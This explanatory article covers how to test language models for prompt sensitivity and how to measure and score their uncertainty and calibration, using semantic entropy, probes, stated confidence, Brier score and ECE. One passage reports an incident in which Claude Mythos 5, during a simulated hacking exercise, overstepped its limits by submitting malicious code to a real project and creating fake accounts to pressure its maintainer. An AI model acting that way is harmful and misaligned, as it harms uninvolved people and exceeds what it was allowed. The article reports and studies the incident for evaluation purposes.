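Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by being honest. In July 2026, a small experiment tested 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It used 26 variations in tone, framing and formatting, with 20 runs of each original prompt and four of each variation. In the sycophancy test, scores for almost all the models changed more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording. The evidence was less clear in the other two tests.

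Few of the variations had a consistent effect across models and tests. The main exception was presenting a request as hypothetical, which raised sycophancy scores, especially for less capable models. This pattern could be due to chance, because the experiment made many comparisons and used only seven original prompts. A hypothetical request may also deserve a different answer from a real one. The results are a good reason to test several wordings before publishing an alignment score, but they don't show which wordings make models behave worse.

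### When a relevant detail makes no difference

A model can also be too insensitive to context. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

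AISI later replayed the scenario in a simulation and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. This did not lower the attack rate, so the model would have passed a test scored only on whether its behaviour was stable.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Ignorance of the harm therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks. But a direct question is a different prompt from a hacking task, so the model may not have been treating the target as real while it attacked.

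The replays really were simulations, which makes the model's behaviour harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A useful test would compare two versions of the same task, one with a simulated target the model has permission to attack and one with an uninvolved person as the target. The tester should specify beforehand that the model passes only if it never attacks the uninvolved person.

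## Obtaining a measure of a model's uncertainty

Repeated runs and edited prompts show how often a model's answers change. Someone about to rely on a single answer needs something more specific, an estimate of how likely that answer is to be wrong. There are six common sources for one:

| Source | What the tester needs | Cost per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A service that reveals them | One answer | Different wordings of one answer split the probability |
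| Agreement among answers | Text only | 5 to 50 answers | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, in its simplest form | About 10 answers, plus comparisons | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Stated percentage | Text only | One answer | Often far too high |
| Words such as "probably" | Text only | One answer | Their meaning varies between tasks |
| Internal activations | The model's weights and a set of marked answers | One answer, after training | May fail on new topics |

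Studies often compare these measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. The model already computes these probabilities when it generates the answer, but many services hide them. For this reason, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 uncertainty measures, could not use them for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6.

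Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a twenty-token answer 12%. The geometric mean is 0.9 in both cases, but it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nineteen tokens are certain and the twentieth, a date, has a probability of 0.3, the mean is still 0.94.

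The other problem is that a model can split its probability between different wordings of the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The most likely text has a probability of only 0.5, but the probability that the model answers Paris in some wording is 0.9.

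These problems matter less with short factual answers. On questions with one correct answer, *Why Don't You Know?* scored each measure on how well it chose which answers to discard, from 0 (no better than random) to 1 (always the wrong ones first). Averaged over five models, the plain probability of the answer scored 0.58, and semantic entropy, which requires generating many more answers, scored 0.59.

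### Semantic entropy, step by step

The simplest measure based on repeated answers is the share that agree with the most common one. Semantic entropy also accounts for how the remaining answers are spread. Kuhn and colleagues calculate it by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring the spread over the groups.

Suppose a model answers the question "In which French city did this architect die?" ten times at a temperature above 0:

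| Answer | Times | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 2 | 0.2 |
| "It was Paris" | 2 | 0.2 |
| "The architect died in Paris" | 2 | 0.2 |
| "Lyon" | 3 | 0.3 |
| "Nice" | 1 | 0.1 |

Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The three wordings for Paris therefore form one group with a share of 0.6. If $p_c$ is the share of group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.90$$

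The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. Treating the five wordings as five different answers would give $3 \times 0.322 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 1.56$ nats. The extra 0.66 nats comes only from the choice between three ways of saying Paris. With ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0, if they all mean the same, to $\ln 10 = 2.30$, if they all differ in meaning.

The calculation doesn't use where the architect died, so the entropy would be 0.90 whether the correct answer was Paris, Nice or a city the model never named.

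The figure also depends on the version of the formula. This example uses counts, which work for any model. Kuhn and colleagues use token probabilities and give every group equal weight in the final average. Averaging that way with the shares above would give 1.34 instead of 0.90, so a threshold chosen for one version won't suit another. Small samples also tend to miss rare answers. If the shares in the table were the model's true probabilities, ten runs would underestimate the entropy by about 0.1 on average.

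Grouping the answers takes judgement. Kuhn and colleagues did this with a small model trained to recognise implication, which agreed with human labels 93% to 96% of the time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where such grouping was too strict. Asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program put these answers in separate groups and so treated the model as uncertain.

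A long answer contains many claims, and two long answers may agree on only some of them. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

Across the 30 combinations of task and model in the main tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on the probabilities of exact texts. The models were small by current standards, and the answers were full sentences, which can vary more in wording than the short answers in *Why Don't You Know?*.

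### When every answer is the same error

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero, just as they would be for a right answer. In the study of 719 business hypotheses, about 16% of the answers that ChatGPT gave all ten times in 2025 were wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples and in its answer at temperature 0. Semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. Semantic entropy could hardly have done better on repeated errors, because their entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. Larger models in the same families made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so their errors were harder to detect overall.

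*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied agreement on a larger scale, using 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family. Each run collected 50 answers per question. On the GPQA science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. It was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high-agreement answers were only slightly less likely to be wrong than answers overall. These figures imply that it was wrong in about 65% of the cases with less agreement. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often, but its high-agreement answers were wrong only 36% of the time.

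GPT-4.1 is an old model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, and GPQA was hard for it, so the 48% is not a forecast for current models. But a smaller check on three newer Claude models found the same kind of overconfidence. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions.

A second model can help measure a model's uncertainty if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Ding found more overlap on GPQA, where the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. Multiple choice makes such overlap more likely, but two models trained on much of the same text may also have learned the same false claim.

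### Reading internal activations

If a model's weights can be downloaded, a tester can also estimate its uncertainty from its activations, the lists of numbers that pass through its layers. The tester marks a set of the model's answers as right or wrong, then trains a small program called a probe to predict the mark from the activations at the last token. After that, assessing a new answer takes only one run of the model.

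Probes caught many of the repeated errors that semantic entropy missed. Tan and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors, and 0.81 to 0.93 after adding a probe that read the activations of a second model given the same answer. But probes trained on trivia and tested on science questions, or the reverse, scored only 0.69 to 0.79 without the second model. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a probe did worse on questions unlike those in its training set. A probe therefore suits someone who will ask one kind of question many times and can mark a few hundred answers first.

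### Stated percentages

To obtain verbalized confidence, the tester asks the model for a percentage, which requires no special access and no second answer. However, the model may just reproduce a confident way of writing. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, found that Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence averaged 95% on questions it got right 48% of the time.

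The form of the request makes a difference. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared several forms on three sets of open questions, using GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. The average AUROCs were:

| What the model gives | Asked once | Asked five times |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "probably" | 0.70 | 0.79 |
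| One answer with a percentage | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two candidates, each with a percentage | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Several candidates and "none of the above", adding up to 100% | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Of the ways to ask a model for its confidence, having it divide 100% between rival answers worked best, perhaps because it then has to consider that its first answer could be wrong. Asking five times and combining the results helped more than any change in how the request was made, but this gives up the main advantage of stated confidence, needing only one answer.

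Some replies contain no usable percentage. When Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence on 50 GPQA questions, the program could read a figure in only 39 cases. A report should count these failures, since the questions without a figure may be harder than the rest.

In a related method, the tester shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The probability of the token "True" is the measure of confidence. If the service doesn't provide token probabilities, the tester can repeat the question and count how often the model answers "True".

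### Words such as "probably"

Most people never ask a model for a percentage, but they see phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" in its answers. These phrases could be informative even if the model uses them differently from people, as long as it uses them consistently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated the model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers and counting the share that did not contradict it. They then defined a phrase's value as the average confidence of the sentences containing it. For example, if "probably" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its value is 0.7.

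For GPT-5, phrase values calculated on one part of a question set differed from the confidence of sentences in the rest by 0.11 on average, and by 0.26 on a different question set. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had similar values, which makes small errors easy to achieve and the phrases less informative.

Most models ranked their phrases in much the same order from task to task, largely because sentences without any hedge kept their place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but little from the choice between "probably" and "possibly". The study measures confidence by agreement, so a repeated error stated without a hedge would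 count as justified.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, 2026) tested whether people read expressions of uncertainty as models use them. They compiled published human ratings of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each (people put "toss-up" at 50% and "definite" at 99%). They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use such expressions in their answers, and converted the expressions to numbers using the human ratings. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where they did worse than chance.

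The models used uncertainty phrases in substantially different ways from people. For instance, they often used "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people do. Duan and colleagues therefore learned a separate table of values for each model from answers marked right or wrong. If "very likely" were the only such phrase in 100 answers and 62 of them were right, its value would be about 0.62. For rare phrases, the method draws on phrases with similar meanings. The learned tables needed only one answer and did about as well as methods that need several samples. Liu and Cohan found that the shifts depend on the task, so a tester should check such a table again before using it on a new kind of question.

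### Varying the wording as well as the sample

Resampling one prompt can miss uncertainty that a small rewording would expose. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is older, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%. Repeating the question would mostly have produced "No" again. When the question was reworded four times, GPT-3 confidently answered "Yes" to two versions and "No" to the other two.

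Their method turns this into a confidence score. It takes the answer to the original question, $y_0$, and compares it with the answers $y_i$ to $k$ altered prompts:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two answers are, and $w_i$ measures how similar the altered prompt is to the original, so that a poor paraphrase counts for less. Two of the four answers match, so with equal weights the confidence is 0.5. The alterations can also be stray punctuation, a different general instruction or a different temperature. The benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts.

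Gao and colleagues reported that this halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on average. However, their models date from 2023 or earlier, and some of the gain came from raising the temperature. In Wang and Zhang's newer comparison, the method was competitive with others that use several answers but was not the best.

Separating the effect of the wording from random sampling again requires several runs of each wording, or the probability of each answer under it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) divides the total uncertainty into sampling uncertainty, which is the average within one wording, and paraphrase uncertainty, which comes from differences between wordings. If $p_j$ is the distribution of answers under wording $j$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $m$ distributions, entropy gives

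$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(p_j) + U_{\text{wording}}$$

In the Jay-Z example, GPT-3's probabilities of "No" under the five wordings were 0.92, 0.17, 0.97, 0.06 and 0.95, assuming the remaining probability belongs to the opposite answer. Their average is 0.61, which has an entropy of 0.67 nats. The entropy for each wording averages only 0.26 nats, so the other 0.41, about three fifths of the total, comes from differences between the wordings. GPT-3 gave one answer a high probability each time, but which answer depended on the wording.

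To estimate the noise floor for $U_{\text{wording}}$, the tester can shuffle the answers between wordings at random, recalculate $U_{\text{wording}}$, repeat this many times and take the average. The tester then subtracts that average from the original value. Five wordings with ten runs each is a reasonable start for important questions, but it requires 50 answers per question.

Rewording can also help when the output is a list of possible answers. Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to set how many options to keep, so that the list includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes paraphrases into account when scoring the options. On three multiple-choice tests with fully reworded questions, the resulting lists contained the right answer 90% to 91% of the time. Lists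 made with a standard score contained it 99% of the time on two of the tests, but exceeding the target usually means keeping more options than necessary.

Some errors also persist when the question is reworded. The people who collected Ding's data wrote their own prompts, yet GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who asked on 28% of the GPQA questions. Most questions had only a few askers, so this figure overstates how many errors would persist across more wordings.

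### Ambiguous questions

If paraphrases of a question preserve its meaning, they also preserve any ambiguity, so disagreement between a model's answers to them is better evidence about the model than about the question. Gao and colleagues attribute such disagreement to the model's limited knowledge, while *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) interprets it as a sign that the question is ambiguous.

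To test whether uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question, the tester has to clarify the question in different ways and see whether the answers change. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a language model write several clarifications of each question, then collected answers to each version. They split the entropy with the same formula, but used clarifications instead of rewordings.

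Suppose a model asked for the capital of Bolivia answers Sucre half the time and La Paz half the time, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. The question can be clarified to ask for either the capital named in the constitution or the seat of government. If the model then always answers Sucre to the first version and La Paz to the second, all of the entropy came from the question's ambiguity. If it still names each city half the time for both versions, all of the entropy remains and the model lacks the knowledge.

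With GPT-3.5, this method distinguished ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. Clarifications written by people raised it to 0.90, so the main difficulty was generating the right clarifications. The method also takes a lot of computation, and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes repeated clarification as too slow for answering medical questions in real time. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses less computation by having a second model read the conflicting answers and classify the cause as an unclear question or missing knowledge. Clarification greatly reduced uncertainty for the questions labelled ambiguous but did little where knowledge was missing.

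But this option needs conflicting answers, and an ambiguous question may not produce any. *Why Don't You Know?* took 539 questions with a single answer and removed details until no interpretation was more likely than another. The models almost never asked what the user meant. They usually chose one interpretation and answered as if the question were clear, so measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

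### Questions with several correct answers

A model's answers can also disagree because a question has more than one correct answer. Wang and colleagues compare two questions that a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 runs. One asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and all 18 correct answers name acetaminophen, so agreement is 0.9. The other asks for an over-the-counter headache drug, and 6 correct answers name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. Agreement is then only 0.3 for acetaminophen and 0.6 for ibuprofen.

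They measured this effect with 12,000 questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy increased from 48% to 62%, but its average agreement fell from 51% to 36%. Agreement fell only about a third as much for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, probably because it had learned fewer of the correct answers.

Their remedy adds up the token probabilities of the different sampled answers. The sum is high when the model has learned two good answers, because both get a high probability. It tends to be low when the model has learned none, because the probability is spread thinly over many answers. This worked well on mixed sets of questions, but it can fail when the model splits its probability between two answers and only one can be right, as with Paris and Lyon, because the sum would be high then too.

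Checking each answer separately avoids some of the problem. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B whether its answer was true, its average confidence fell only from 79% to 76% as the number of correct answers rose. But 79% was far above its 48% accuracy on single-answer questions. For open-ended requests such as product recommendations, a tester can decide beforehand which answers are acceptable and measure how often the model gives any other answer.

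### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by searching, running programs and acting on the results. Its confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether it will complete the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and its 95% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. If failures are independent, it completes the task $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time. If all the failures occur in the same 5% of runs, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no run has more than one failure, it succeeds only 50% of the time.

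Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and test it on records from four models working for up to 50 steps. Errors at different steps were linked, as expected when each step builds on earlier output, so multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong confidence for the whole task. Some of the uncertainty also comes from outside the model. For example, a search tool may return an outdated page, and the model's confidence can't reflect a fault the model can't detect.

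The agents' own stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in long tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring confidence at fixed checkpoints during a task. An estimate at the end may come too late, because the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

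## Scoring whether confidence matches accuracy

Once every answer has a confidence score, the tester marks each answer right or wrong and compares confidence with accuracy. Testers commonly use four measures, which can rank the same models in different orders.

### Four measures and a worked example

Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For $n$ answers, the Brier score is the average squared difference:

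$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. Without the square, the same formula gives the signed calibration gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

A positive gap means overconfidence. However, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) limits this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with average confidence $\bar p_b$, and a share $\bar y_b$ of them are right, then

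$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b - \bar y_b|$$

Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get seven right:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Signed gap | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
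| 90% every time | 0.25 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 70% every time | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the seven right answers, 60% on the three wrong ones | 0.115 | +0.11 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first score is $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$, and the second is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. The model that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it states the same confidence for right and wrong answers, so a user can't tell which answers to double-check. The third model has the worst calibration error of the three, yet a user could catch every mistake by checking the answers it gives at 60% confidence.

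The Brier score favours the third model because it combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a group of answers all have confidence $p$, and a share $q$ of them are right, their average squared error is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the miscalibration. The second is zero only if the answers in the group are all right or all wrong, so it shrinks as the confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. For any $q$, the total is lowest when $p = q$, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

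A model with accuracy $a$ that always states confidence $a$ gets a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. It can get a better (lower) score only if its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This baseline is 0.21 at 70% accuracy but 0.09 at 90%, so the Brier scores of two models with different accuracy are not directly comparable.

### When a low calibration error means little

Some real models behave much like the one that always states 70%. In a small test reported in *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, GPT-4o ranked as the best calibrated by ECE because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy.

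A confidence score can also have a good AUROC without helping anyone choose between two answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions of varying difficulty and a confidence score that depended only on the question's difficulty, not on the model's answer. The score had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score still helps to decide which questions to send to an expert.

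ECE has a noise floor too. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, with 20 in each of ten bins. The share of right answers in each bin will still differ from the stated confidence by chance, which makes the expected ECE about 0.07. It is lower if most answers fall in a few bins or have stated confidence near 0% or 100%. To estimate the floor for real data, the tester can randomly mark each answer right or wrong, using its stated confidence as the probability that it is right, then calculate the ECE and average over a thousand repeats.

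### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure. It tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each at temperature 1. The set has 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Models had to give a letter and a percentage, with 25% defined in the prompt as a random guess among the four options. Guessing at random and always stating 25% scores $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, which serves as the chance baseline.

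The table shows the four best results and the five models that scored worse than the baseline. The yardstick column is calculated from each accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Yardstick $a(1-a)$ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
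| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The two leaders have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini was right more often, which lowers the score by itself. Its confidence improved on the baseline by 28%, compared with 44% for Claude's and 50% for the human's.

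A model can score worse than chance even when its confidence matches its accuracy. The chance baseline is the score of a guesser who is right one time in four and always states 25% confidence. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.25, which is worse. A better comparison for each model is the score it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat that score, so their confidence was of some use. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse.

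The mixture of questions may also make the top models look better than they are. Suppose a model states 25% confidence on the 50 unknowable questions and gets 25% of them right, then states 90% on the other 150 and gets 90% right. It would score 0.114, with an AUROC of 0.81, although it can't separate right from wrong answers within either group. Recognising which questions are unknowable could therefore account for much of a top score.

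The human result is a weak baseline because it comes from one volunteer, who answered the questions in a single session with internet access and a minute for each. Another person might have scored very differently. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that two models beat the volunteer, but the margin was 0.002, smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.006 for Claude and 0.012 for Gemini). Confidence Bench's *A Benchmark for Gauging Overconfidence in LLMs* describes an earlier version of the test, which had 100 questions and a scale from −10,000 to 1,000. Its human tester scored 397, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. The questions and scoring have changed since then, but models seem to have closed much of that gap.

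### Results for newer models

ConfidenceBench does not include the models released since. The closest substitute is *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which asked six models 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, three times each. When the models received only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Those averages imply a Brier score of about 0.17, worse than the 0.14 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 82.9%.

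Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. It put 97 answers in the top band, with an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. But of the 20 answers it gave with 80% to 89% confidence, only 65% were right. Treating each band as a single value gives a Brier score of about 0.09, almost the same as its yardstick, and an AUROC of about 0.72. Fable 5's confidence was at roughly the right level, but it was only moderately useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

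The scoring program in this test marked some correct answers wrong because they were written in an unexpected form, which makes models look overconfident. A more lenient program accepted another 46 answers across all six models and both document conditions, or about four per model and condition. That is too few to explain a typical model's errors, or the 21 errors GPT-5.6 Sol made.

A larger version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, was far more overconfident about research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate that chance for each. It then tried to resolve them. On the 87 valid problems, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351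 and the ECE was 0.513.

These figures are based on forecasts of future success, which are harder to give than confidence in a finished answer. The rules also forbade estimates below 50%, and the model solved only 10% of the problems, so the average gap between its estimates and its success rate had to be at least 40 points. Still, the estimates were useful for choosing which problems to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, though with only nine successes its standard error is about 0.10.

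### Why the verdict depends on difficulty

GPT-5.6 Sol looks well calibrated on an easier task. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez also ran, its average confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy 97.1%. On the document questions its confidence was almost the same, but its accuracy was 14 points lower.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 11 older models. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions. To vary the difficulty without changing the task, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models then stated the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years, and the researchers checked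 that probability against US life tables. The models stated 34% on average for a margin of one year, when the true figure was 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, when the true figure was 92%.

Any model whose confidence varies too little with difficulty will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A tester can therefore get either result from the same model by choosing harder or easier questions, and an average over both may hide the problem. Its severity varies between models. On the life-expectancy task, reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for models without a reasoning stage.

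### 685,000 scientific answers

A much larger study reached a more pessimistic conclusion about stated confidence. In February 2026, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared four measures on 685,000 answers from 12 open-weight models. The questions came from eight sets, ranging from school arithmetic to the graduate-level science of GPQA. The models reasoned at length and answered each prompt ten times, and all four measures used the same stored answers:

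| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Mostly a few high values, with almost no relation to accuracy |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | Mostly close to 1, whether the answer was right or wrong |
| Product of token confidences, adjusted for meaning | Close to 0 for nearly every long answer |
| Share of the ten answers that agree | Well calibrated across models and question sets |

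The third result is partly arithmetic, since even at 99% confidence per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would get an overall probability of 0.004%. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one option letter, whether it was right or wrong. Rescaling can't fix such scores, because it can help only if higher scores still go with better answers.

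*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also supports using agreement. It compared 21 measures on trivia, mathematics and programming, and the two that did best overall use the similarity between repeated answers. The results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first. One of the two does not produce a number between 0 and 1, so a tester would have to convert it before using it as a probability.

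The good result for agreement seems to contradict Ding, who found that GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to GPQA questions were wrong 48% of the time. Müller and colleagues asked about each multiple-choice option separately, which may partly explain the difference. Suppose a model consistently favours B when the answer is C. It wrongly accepts B and rejects C, but it correctly rejects A and D, so half of its judgements are right. An error rate of 48% per answer would become 24% per judgement. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also did well on the arithmetic questions, which had no options.

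ConfidenceBench did not measure agreement, so the two studies differ only over stated confidence. Several things may account for that:

- **The task.** A quarter of ConfidenceBench consists of questions that a model can recognise as unanswerable. On the scientific questions, a model has to notice a mistake in its own long chain of reasoning.
- **The models.** ConfidenceBench tested commercial models, the best of them from 2026. Müller and colleagues' models were open and dated from August 2025 or earlier, and stated confidence worked somewhat better for the gpt-oss models, which were among the newest.
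- **The request.** ConfidenceBench asked for the percentage along with the answer and explained what 25%, 50% and 100% mean. Müller and colleagues asked for it after the answer was complete.
- **The scoring.** Müller and colleagues summarised each calibration plot by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, with equal weight for every bin that wasn't empty. A few answers at unusual percentages can therefore hide a real relationship. Conversely, a model that was always exactly 20 points too confident would have a perfect correlation.

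A third study suggests that the choice of model does not fully explain the difference. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for first in ConfidenceBench, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. It gave 100% confidence for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. Its ECE was 0.15, the second highest of six models.

### Rewording the request for confidence

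A tester can check confidence scores for prompt sensitivity in the same way as answers. Xia and colleagues reworded prompts and looked only at cases where the answer kept its meaning. They tested ten confidence measures, including stated confidence, and most changed little. But most were also poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings, so a steady score is not necessarily informative.

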